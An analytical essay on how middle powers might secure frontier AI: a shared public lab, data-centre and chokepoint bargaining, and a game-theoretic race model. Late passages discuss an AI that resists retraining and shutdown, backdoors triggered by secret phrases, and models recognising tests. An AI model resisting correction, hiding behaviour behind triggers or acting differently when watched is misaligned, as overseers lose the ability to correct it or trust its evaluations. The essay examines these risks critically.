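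Most training data is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to write and label examples, which each American company does separately. Members of a shared lab could share this cost, and their domestic companies might contribute data in return for preferential access to the models.

Members would contribute money, compute, data or staff in proportion to their means, as CERN's members contribute money. They could receive licensing rights in the same proportion. Appointed leaders would run the lab day to day without waiting for every government to agree. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the blueprint, said in October 2025 that it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that middle powers were too late, as Hemmadi reported.

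### Leicht's $500 billion plan

Leicht usually advises middle powers to bargain for access to American models. He wrote his plan in case that fails, because he thinks frontier AI matters enormously and Washington cannot be trusted to share it. He invites readers to treat the plan either as a proposal or as proof that the idea is absurd.

His coalition would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join reliably, since they depend on American security guarantees, but would still allow them to join. Other countries could pay for access without getting a vote. Members would commit most of their resources in advance, in a form they could not take back if Washington offered them a better deal.

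The lab would work like a private company run by a small group of researchers, but its shares would be publicly owned, as Airbus's once were by European governments. Each government would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with it. Leicht would buy out roughly half of the middle-power AI sector for its staff and technology, but would not build on companies such as Mistral, which he thinks top researchers no longer believe in.

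His itemised costs come to between $486 billion and $511 billion:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep voters and industries on side, such as cheaper electricity | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and public computers until the new ones open | $25 billion |
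| Power generation, grids and energy bills | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that his compute figures may be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. Some of the staff costs look generous. He budgets $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers, but at his own top rate of $8 million a year they would cost $4.8 billion. Lowering the staff budget would hardly change the total, since chips and data centres account for more than half of it.

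The plan would cost an average of $125 billion a year, about half a per cent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four companies could spend $740 billion that year, about six times the coalition's annual budget. Leicht considers this comparison misleading because the companies serve billions of users, while the lab would have few customers for most of the four years.

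Meta is a more worrying comparison, since its budget is slightly larger than the coalition's and has not put it at the frontier. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies have been able to spend billions on a leading model, and three of them have little to show for it.

In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht said that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the lab's price. At that rate, the price had reached roughly $600 billion by December 2026. He thought that probably no treasury would agree to pay, because the lab would have no clear way to earn the money back.

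The blueprint and Leicht disagree most about what the investment would be worth if the lab fell short. Abecassis and colleagues say it would not be a total loss, because the members would keep the data centres, trained staff and datasets. Leicht thinks a lab that stays a few months behind the frontier is not worth the money, because importing American models is cheaper if access to the frontier is open, and a second-rate model does not help if it is closed.

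He is right about tasks that need the newest model, such as defending against an attacker who has it. He is less convincing about other tasks, because a lagging domestic model could still scan code and keep hospitals and tax offices running during a cut-off. But an open-weight model can already do that for a tiny fraction of $500 billion, so the lab's extra value still depends mostly on reaching the frontier.

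### What a frontier training run needs

According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other six G7 members had 79,000 combined. The United States had nearly 14 times as much as those six. These numbers cover only known clusters, so they are better for comparing countries than for measuring total capacity.

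Abecassis and colleagues based their cost forecasts on one expensive model, xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $480 million to train. The cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so they applied that rate to each later year and reached $1.1 billion for 2026. The forecasts exclude staff costs and cover only one training run, though a leading developer may do several in a year.

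By late 2026 these forecasts looked too high for at least one leading developer. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He argued that better algorithms had become more important than larger runs. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because Kaplan's claim covers only "most" models.

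By a rough calculation, a coalition using all 79,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 37 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice, so the run would need about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million. This is far below the blueprint's forecast for 2026, and several middle powers could afford it alone.

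### Why know-how is worth more

Other labs could not train a frontier model as cheaply as Anthropic can, because they lack the methods that let it use so little compute. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a lab whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as many operations. Its training run would cost about $1.1 billion and occupy the 79,000 chips for almost ten months instead of 37 days, and the frontier would have moved by the time it finished.

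Much of the leading labs' advantage comes after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, from reinforcement learning, in which it learns to do tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A coalition with enough chips would still have to build its own environments.

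Developers guard this knowledge closely. The American non-profit METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing the evidence would risk giving others a roadmap to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that frontier labs had "no moat" against rivals. That may still be true of the ideas themselves, which spread within months, but followers are always working with older ideas than the leaders.

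Following the leading developers is still valuable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. Chinese developers learn by training on American models' answers and adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work, among other techniques.

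Leicht wants the lab to learn frontier developers' working methods by hiring their former employees, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". But he expects this to become less useful as companies divide up their secrets internally and hand more of the research to AI agents.

A new lab could not gain the advantage of those agents by hiring staff. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its systems as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A new lab would have to rent weaker agents from its competitors until it could build its own, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

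Kaplan's statement therefore justifies only a small cut to Leicht's budget. Leicht's plan calls for 3 million chips, which together would be about seven times as powerful as the known American clusters counted in the blueprint. Most of them are for experiments, AI agents and reinforcement learning. Kaplan himself says that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. A coalition that bought only enough compute for one training run could make a respectable model once, but would soon fall behind.

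### CERN, Airbus and Galileo

Supporters of a shared lab often point to three earlier European projects. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that governments can run one together for decades. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and members contribute roughly according to national income. But CERN spends around 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, about a hundredth of Leicht's annual budget for the lab. It publishes its results and does no military work, so members would gain little by leaving with what they had learned. It also had no commercial rival when it built the Large Hadron Collider, which took 14 years from approval to first beam.

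Airbus had to catch up with Boeing. France and West Germany agreed to build its first airliner in 1969, and it first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Leicht wants to copy the way governments financed Airbus through the long years before it could support itself. But an airliner stays on sale for decades, while Leicht thinks reaching the frontier once would help for about three months, so an AI lab that took even five years to catch up would have failed.

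Like the proposed shared lab, the EU's satellite navigation system, Galileo, was meant to end reliance on a service that the United States could withdraw. EU ministers approved it in 2002 and hoped to have it working by 2008, but the first services began in December 2016. Private companies were supposed to pay most of the cost of putting the satellites into orbit, until the partnership collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over. That experience fits Leicht's assumption that treasuries would have to pay most of a shared lab's early costs.

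The projects succeeded at goals that changed slowly or not at all. Abecassis and colleagues concede that this kind of project would need to change a great deal to work at the speed of AI. Leicht hopes for a frontier model about two years after launch, and notes that Germany built terminals for liquefied gas in ten months after Russia cut its supplies in 2022. The terminals show how quickly a frightened government can build, but German engineers already knew how to build them.

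### American chips and American retaliation

Either version of the lab would run on American chips. The blueprint assumes that the United States will keep selling them, and says that ending this dependence would need a separate investment in semiconductors. Leicht thinks the assumption is unsafe. A government that restricted Fable 5 because of its hacking skills would have little reason to supply chips for a European equivalent that it could not control. The chips come almost entirely from one American company, so an export ban would be easy to enforce.

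A ban on chip exports would hurt most early on. In the first year, it would leave members with half-empty data centres and staff to pay. Once the data centres were full, the lab could keep training on the chips it had while they slowly became outdated. To prevent a ban, Leicht relies partly on Nvidia, which wants more customers and has influence in Washington, and partly on a threat by the coalition to withhold European chipmaking machines and other supplies. Making that threat to protect the lab would use up most of the members' bargaining power.

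Leicht told Reed that the United States might also retaliate by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods, ending intelligence sharing, or reducing its support for European security, including in Ukraine. It could draw members away one at a time by offering them data centres and exemptions from export controls. The British government would find it hard to choose between such an offer and the lab's unfinished model.

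The earlier projects met milder forms of the same pressure. American officials opposed Galileo until 2004, when the EU agreed to change its signal so that American forces could jam it in wartime without jamming their own. The first Airbus used American engines, much as the lab would use American chips, and the United States did not stop their sale. It later challenged Airbus's subsidies at the World Trade Organization, and in 2019 it won the right to put tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year, but by then Airbus was strong enough to survive that easily.

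These precedents suggest that the United States tolerates a European rival that it does not take seriously, then bargains once that rival has succeeded. Leicht's plan depends on the same sequence. However, many officials believe that frontier AI could threaten national security, which no American government believed of a European airliner.

### How another lab can make a race more dangerous

If the coalition overcame all this, the world would have one more frontier developer. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute used game theory to show why that might be bad for everyone. Their model has four rules:

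1. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, which reflects its skill and resources.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its final score is its capability minus *s*. The highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins without one. The number *e*, for enmity, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's victory seems as bad as a disaster.

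Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will cut corners to win if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore cannot afford more safety than Δ/*e*. A smaller lead or greater enmity forces it to take more risk.

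For example, an American lab with a capability of 1.0 might face a Chinese lab at 0.4, with *e* at 1. The American lead is 0.6, so the American lab chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of a disaster is 40 per cent. Middle powers then build a lab with a capability of 0.8, which shrinks the lead to 0.2. The American lab still wins the race, but it cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster doubles to 80 per cent.

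The result changes if the new lab is less hostile. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give every team the same enmity, but their reasoning also works if the middle powers' lab has an enmity (*e*) of 0.25 towards the Americans. At an American safety level of 0.6, letting the Americans win is worth 0.45 to the new lab, while beating them is worth at most 0.4. The new lab therefore has no reason to lower its safety level to win, so the American lab still has only the Chinese one to worry about, and the risk stays at 40 per cent.

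In another version of the model, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding a third team to two then raises the winner's average safety level if *e* is below one seventh and lowers it if *e* is higher. When *e* is 0.1, the average rises from 0.61 to 0.63, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can take more care. If the teams are bitter enemies, the average falls from 0.33 to 0.25.

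Leicht expects governments to pay for a shared lab only if they come to see American control of AI as intolerable, which corresponds to high enmity in the model. The coalition is therefore most likely to build the lab in the circumstances where the model predicts it would do the most harm.

### How well the model fits

The model simplifies by assuming a single winner and a single moment of danger, and by treating safety purely as a cost. But a developer whose agents break into other people's computers loses customers and invites regulation, so some safety work pays for itself.

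The new lab would also join a race that is already close. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on Anthropic's capability index and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, though Anthropic tested the two in different configurations. In the race model, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters when capabilities are known. A middle-power lab six months behind both would not change that gap, so it would add little to the pressure on either company.

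The shared lab could matter much more if the American developers agreed to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that labs adopt common limits and not cross them until they can monitor their models better. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them. A publicly funded lab hurrying to catch up would make such restraint harder to sustain. ChinaTalk's analysis is somewhat reassuring, because a follower that learns from the leaders has less to copy when they slow down. But that would no longer apply once the lab reached the frontier, which is its purpose.

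The low compute figures also make restraint harder, because many proposed agreements rely on dangerous training needing clusters large enough for inspectors to find. backslashN worries that if such training takes only 10^26 operations, small unmonitored clusters could soon be enough. Another commenter in the thread replied that the strongest models may still need more. If backslashN is right, the problem exists even without a shared lab, but the lab would make it worse because its methods could leak to people whom inspectors aren't watching.

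### Whether a public lab would raise standards

Abecassis and colleagues expect the lab to improve safety through what they call a race to the top. Researchers who dislike the secrecy of American companies would move to a lab that made responsible development its goal, and its rivals would have to improve to keep their staff. The lab would have no duty to make short-term profits, so it could spend more time on trustworthiness.

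Anthropic has tested the idea itself. Dario Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. This evidence is his own account of his company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so encourages others to race. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. That is good news for middle powers, because LawZero and the UK AI Security Institute can publish better methods without training a frontier model.

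The lab's freedom from commercial pressure may not last. Leicht notes that it would at first avoid some of the worst incentives, such as the pull towards addictive consumer products. But he expects it to need revenue eventually, and suggests that governments may have to push their own companies to buy from it. A government that had borrowed its share of $500 billion would not welcome a safety team's advice to delay the first product by six months.

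Starting late with limited compute could also lead the lab to train its models in a riskier way. Kaplan warns that developers who cannot scale up pretraining will rely more on reinforcement learning, which can amplify bad behaviour if training environments are carelessly designed. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion that larger models are safer.

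The argument about power is stronger. A few American companies and the US executive branch can decide who uses the best models, and in June 2026 it took only a single letter to do so. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a lab with many owners would find it harder to withhold a model from everyone else, because its members' interests differ. Customers in third countries would have another supplier, and the American government would gain less by cutting them off. Members' armies and regulators could also inspect the model, its training data and the staff's test records from the start of development. AISI has no legal right to such access at a Californian company, and the AI Office's clearest right to it begins only once a model is on sale in the EU.

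Shared ownership could make it harder for the lab to act quickly. If its model started to misbehave, a government whose country had many jobs at the lab's data centres might vote against switching the model off. Members would have to agree on who could halt a training run, and under what conditions, before any of them had a product to protect.

Each additional frontier lab is also another place from which someone could steal a frontier model. The lab would spread its staff across several cities to satisfy its members and recruit quickly from foreign companies, and both would give spies more opportunities to infiltrate it. Leicht wants members' security services to protect the project. That protection would have to start on the first day, because a stolen model would give attackers the lab's capabilities without its safeguards.

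The coalition could remove much of the danger in the race model by adopting a binding charter before the lab starts. The charter could commit the lab to accept any limits that the leading American developers accept, to use the same independent evaluators, and not to use a rival's pause to overtake it. American developers would then have less reason to fear a lab close behind them. The members would find this promise hardest to keep when it mattered, after they had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and were a few months from the lead.

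## The proposal to trade data centres and chip equipment for access

Anton Leicht estimated the cost of the shared lab, but he regards it as a last resort. He would rather see middle powers invest in things that American developers need, such as electricity, data centres and chipmaking machines, and trade them for guaranteed access to the best models. Forethought has a similar plan, in which middle powers would first keep as much economic and military weight as they can while AI advances. They would then use it to have the most advanced American AI designed so that it refuses to help crush them.

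Both plans assume that the United States needs its allies. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* supports this assumption, predicting that even the leading powers will stay dependent on outside resources and other countries. Leicht adds that AI multiplies the output of a country's existing industry. Suppose China had twice America's industrial capacity. To match Chinese output, the United States would need an AI multiplier twice as large as China's. If allied factories raised the American side's capacity to 1.6 times America's own, a multiplier 25 per cent larger than China's would be enough.

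### Wide adoption

The simplest way for a middle power to gain bargaining power is to buy a lot of AI. Forethought argues that the more a country uses American models, the more it costs developers to cut it off. *The Race Worth Winning*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes adoption as the AI race in which middle powers can still compete and even lead.

In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects customers to have less influence than they had with software. Another copy of an office program cost Microsoft almost nothing, so every buyer was worth having. But every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips, and a developer with more demand than it can serve can sell the capacity a lost customer would have used to someone else.

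Adoption also makes the buyer vulnerable to a cut-off. A hospital that runs its records and rotas on an American model would lose far more if access ended than the developer would lose in subscription revenue. Adoption may still make economic sense, but it gives a country leverage only if that country can switch to a fallback.

### Hosting data centres

Leicht therefore wants to offer developers what they are short of. His exchange, which he calls compute-for-access, would work like this:

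1. A government offers land, quick permits and cheap or guaranteed electricity.
2. An American developer or cloud company pays for a data centre and uses it to run models for customers.
3. The developer promises in the contract that any model it sells in the United States will also be on sale in the host country. Leicht calls this access parity.
4. If the company breaks the promise, the host cuts the power, and the company is left with an expensive building it cannot use.
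5. If the US government orders a restriction, the company has its own money at stake and lobbies for an exemption.

In June 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit with a podcast on AI, that a country offering about a gigawatt within one to two years could probably get such a deal. Developers might also want data centres abroad as a hedge against political opposition to them in the United States.

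The talks that have become public involve much smaller sites. NDTV Profit's *AI Compute Race* relays a CNBC report that Anthropic had discussed sites of 20 to 30 megawatts in Britain and the Nordic countries, while agreeing to rent about 460 megawatts in West Virginia for roughly $45 billion. At the same price per megawatt, a 25-megawatt site would rent for about $2.5 billion. Anthropic could lose a site of that size without much trouble, so threatening to cut its power would give the host little leverage. Hosts may gain leverage as developers use more of their chips for inference, which can run on many small sites.

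Earlier deals give little evidence that the exchange works. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the data centre programme led by OpenAI. Chatham House thinks the country won substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. Leicht thinks it could not ask for much because getting American permission to import the chips was already difficult. Either way, the June order made no exception for the Emirates.

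Stargate's site in Norway became a Microsoft project after OpenAI partly withdrew. Britain signed a technology agreement with the US government, but in December 2025 American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI then backed away from its British data centre plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices. This is why Leicht prefers contracts with companies to agreements with Washington, but when he spoke in June he knew of no such contract that guaranteed access.

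Caffarra (2026) objects in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that supporters of such deals would have Europe accept almost any terms for frontier models. The terms could worsen if Britain, Norway and Canada bid against one another with cheaper electricity. She also attacks Leicht's newer proposal to combine European industrial data and expertise with American models in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, because she expects it to deepen Europe's capture. Her objection is stronger for data than for electricity, because a host can switch off the power after ten years, but a factory cannot take back data that an American developer has already used for training.

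Leicht warns that American companies will hesitate to put their models in badly secured data centres, where spies could steal the weights, so the host has to pay for security first. The host may also need air defence, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf showed.

### Dutch machines and Korean memory

Controlling a chokepoint gives a country more bargaining power than hosting a data centre, because the buyer cannot quickly find another supplier. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Leicht suggests that allies keep supplying such inputs exclusively to the United States in return for a share of what it makes with them.

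How quickly a cutoff would affect American AI developers depends on what is withheld. An embargo on ASML's new machines would first hurt two other middle powers, because many of the machines go to TSMC in Taiwan and to the Korean memory makers. American developers would notice only when new factories fell behind schedule. Refusing to service existing machines would affect them sooner. A halt in Korean memory shipments would probably affect them fastest, since Nvidia cannot finish its AI chips without memory, although the American company Micron also makes some.

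All of these are slow compared with the June order, which took effect within hours. A chokepoint might deter a year-long cut-off, but it would not help a hospital during a three-week one.

So far the Dutch chokepoint has mostly attracted pressure. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019 and restricted some older ones in 2023, both after American lobbying. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj concludes that ASML has given the Dutch almost no real leverage, because the United States can retaliate through defence, finance and trade. guywj proposes that countries pool their chokepoints, drawing on a sketch by Judith Dada in the Economist that combines Dutch and Japanese chip equipment, Korean memory, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise.

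Like the shared lab, such a coalition could fail if the United States drew its members away one by one. But it would not need $500 billion, and if it held together for a few years, the same governments could then build the lab.

Countries without a chokepoint can try to create one. Chatham House advises concentrating on one or two areas and blocking foreign takeovers of promising companies, as Britain failed to do with DeepMind. Leicht looks for services that will be scarce once AI makes intelligence abundant. If AI designs medicines faster than anyone can test them, a country with quick, trustworthy clinical trials would have something every developer needs.

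The harshest version of the threat is to supply China instead. Forethought considers this the only credible alternative to begging for American access, though it concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would now discuss. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes a milder threat, that a bloc would switch to open-weight models or European chip designs. The milder threat is safer because selling ASML's best machines to China would shrink the American lead, and in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a smaller lead makes both sides cut corners on safety.

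### Buying stakes in developers

Forethought also suggests that governments invest billions or even trillions of dollars in leading developers in return for guaranteed access, once those companies list on the stock market. A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion would cost $50 billion, a tenth of Leicht's price for the lab. The stake would give the government a share of the profits, which could partly make up for income that moves from the country's workers to American developers.

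Shares are weak protection against a cut-off. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in Amazon and in Google's parent company, both large investors in Anthropic, but Norwegian users still lost access to Fable 5. No shareholder can force a company to defy an export order. The American government could also freeze the shares in a serious dispute, as Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

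### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which of these purchases pays off depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment sort possible futures into four worlds by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top models are than open-source models and other low-cost substitutes. They place Chokepoint World where progress is fast and the premium is large. The table places the other three where their names suggest, and its last column gives the investment that would probably do best in each world.

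| World | Progress | Gap | Best investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Adoption, using cheap models |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Access deals and the security standards they require |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Rapid adoption, and defences against misuse |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Chokepoints |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group pulls ahead because performance depends on huge amounts of compute. Developers stop rivals from distilling their models, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap with China grows. Washington then has the motive and the means to restrict access to the best systems. A country needs something to bargain with, because a domestic copy of last year's model is of little use against an attacker with this year's. The shared lab would be most valuable in this world but also hardest to build.

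Bargaining matters less when open models are close behind the best American ones, because a country that is denied an American model can run an open one instead. But attackers can run open models too. If progress is also fast, spending on hospital security and disease surveillance does more good than a contract for early access.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether the gap will grow. Progress has been fast, and Zhipu's open-weight model apparently matched some of Mythos Preview's hacking skills within months. But American chip rules and measures against distillation are slowing Chinese developers, which tends to widen the gap.

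In their Carnegie paper, Winter-Levy and his co-authors conclude that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. This gives the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea good reason to protect the chokepoints they have. It helps Canada or Britain less, because chokepoints can take a long time to build. ASML took about two decades to turn extreme ultraviolet light into a working production machine. For countries like Canada and Britain, the purchases that are useful in most futures are cheaper: testers, a practised fallback and better defences. Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments that are unsure to keep their options open and hedge against the most dangerous futures.

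### An AI that refuses to attack other states

Forethought's second stage applies if bargaining has failed and the United States is on its way to total dominance. Middle powers would first demand a pause in AI development. They would also demand that superintelligence, when it comes, refuse to attack other countries or otherwise interfere with their sovereignty. It could still make the United States far richer than everyone else. A stronger version of this demand would also require it to guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI.

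Optimistically, the United States would lose little by agreeing to this deal. It would give up the power to seize control of other countries, but Forethought does not think seizing control is an important American aim. In return, those countries would keep trading with the United States and would not attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

But the promise would bind only if no American government could undo it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one or destroying the data centres it runs on. Forethought acknowledges that this means permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Americans might well consider insane. People who worry about loss of control also most want to avoid an AI that resists correction and shutdown. If its training had gone slightly wrong, nobody could repair it, so the demand would protect middle powers from the United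 States but put everyone at risk from the AI.

Forethought expects the handover to be more gradual in practice, with no clear moment when humans lose the ability to take back control. Because middle powers' leverage falls as the United States pulls ahead, it wants them to start now with smaller demands. They could ask to see the written rules that developers train government models to follow, and argue that military AI should obey international law.

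### How anyone could check the promise

Even the smaller demands would be hard to verify. Published rules show what a developer intended, but not how the model behaves. A foreign inspector could also ask the model, in a simulation, to shut down an ally's power grid. If it refused 1,000 times out of 1,000, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that it agrees in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such cases.

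That figure applies only to situations like the ones tested. A developer can train a model to behave well until it sees a secret phrase, and an inspector would have almost no chance of guessing the phrase. The model might also recognise that it was being tested, as a version of Mythos 5.2 apparently often did at AISI. Watching the training would help with both problems, but inspectors would then have to confirm that the US military's classified computers were running the model they had watched and no other.

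To check the permanent promise, inspectors would have to judge whether any combination of people and other AIs could overpower the system. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

The US government has already punished a developer for much weaker limits. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology when the company refused to give up its restrictions on military use. By October about 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude, but the Pentagon's exclusion stood. A model that refused orders against another country would give the Pentagon a far stronger reason to object.

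### Whether a deal would have survived 2026

The June order is a test of compute-for-access because it went against the commercial interest of a leading American developer. Leicht wrote that month that no economic interdependence truly binds the current administration, and that allies had lost access as a side effect of domestic policy. He still thinks access deals are the best option, though he accepts they won't work in every scenario.

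He told 80,000 Hours that the order was a distraction, because nobody in the United States could use Fable 5 either, so an access parity contract would not have been broken. The deals are meant to protect against cases where Americans get a model and foreigners don't, which he expects to happen mainly where security worries are mild.

A week after Leicht spoke on 19 June, the government's exemptions restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, no organisation outside the United States had access to it, according to a letter from AISI's director quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Both models were restricted. Leicht agrees that a data centre is not enough to get access to such models, and that allies would also need to meet American security standards, including on ties to China.

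South Korea shows how much those standards can matter. Leicht's interviewer cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos access to SK Telecom, which officials alleged had Chinese ties. South Korea's hold over memory chips did not prevent the order.

By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A developer's promise of access is worth less when the government decides who gets it. Standard contracts also excuse a provider that withdraws a service because the law requires it. A host would need a clause letting it cut power to the data centre whatever the reason for the withdrawal, and many companies would refuse to build on those terms.

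Lobbying may still have helped to end the June controls, and a developer with gigawatts of capacity abroad would have lobbied harder. In October, after AISI regained access, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that when relying on another country's technology "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

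### Retaliation and replacement

Using a chokepoint would invite retaliation where the middle power is weakest. The ECFR says Washington has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. South Korea relies on American troops, and much of Europe relies on American intelligence. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports to regain access to a chatbot, it could lose far more than that access. Leicht calls withholding the machines to slow AI down a desperation move. As a way to win access, withholding them would be credible only in response to a severe, lasting cut-off.

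Threats to cut off supply also push the buyer to replace the supplier sooner. Marks, in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, argues that American pressure drives middle powers to escape the chokepoints that Washington controls. The same logic applies to the United States, where TSMC has pledged $165 billion for plants in Arizona and SK Hynix plans to package memory in Indiana. These plants will still need Dutch machines, so ASML's position should last longer than Korea's or Taiwan's. But AI might shorten that time. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the leader's advantage can only grow once AI does most of the work that holds back AI research, and a superpower that far ahead might find it easier to replace its foreign suppliers.

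Middle powers therefore have a reason to negotiate soon, while the threat is strong enough to work without being carried out. The United States also has a reason to listen now. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the US lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads.

### Safety problems that access would leave

Guaranteed access would address one danger, the loss of a model that defenders rely on. It would not have prevented the break-ins during tests in 2026, because the developers were running those models themselves and organisations could be victims whether or not they were customers. It also would not correct an outdated entry in a targeting database, like the one involved at Minab.

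Access to frontier models doesn't prevent them from misbehaving. If Claude or GPT-6 has an undiscovered fault, equal access would expose British and Japanese hospitals to it on the same day as American ones. Criminals could still use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, and defenders would still need staff to install patches. New data centres would also give frontier developers more compute at a time when some of their leaders want to slow down.

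Negotiators could ask for safety terms as well as access, such as pre-release versions of new models for national testers, prompt reports of incidents and near misses, and a right to stop an agent that is causing harm in the host country. A data centre in Britain is subject to British law, so inspectors could check how well its operator isolates the agents that run there. They would learn much less about how the developer trained the model, because under most of these deals training would still take place in the United States.
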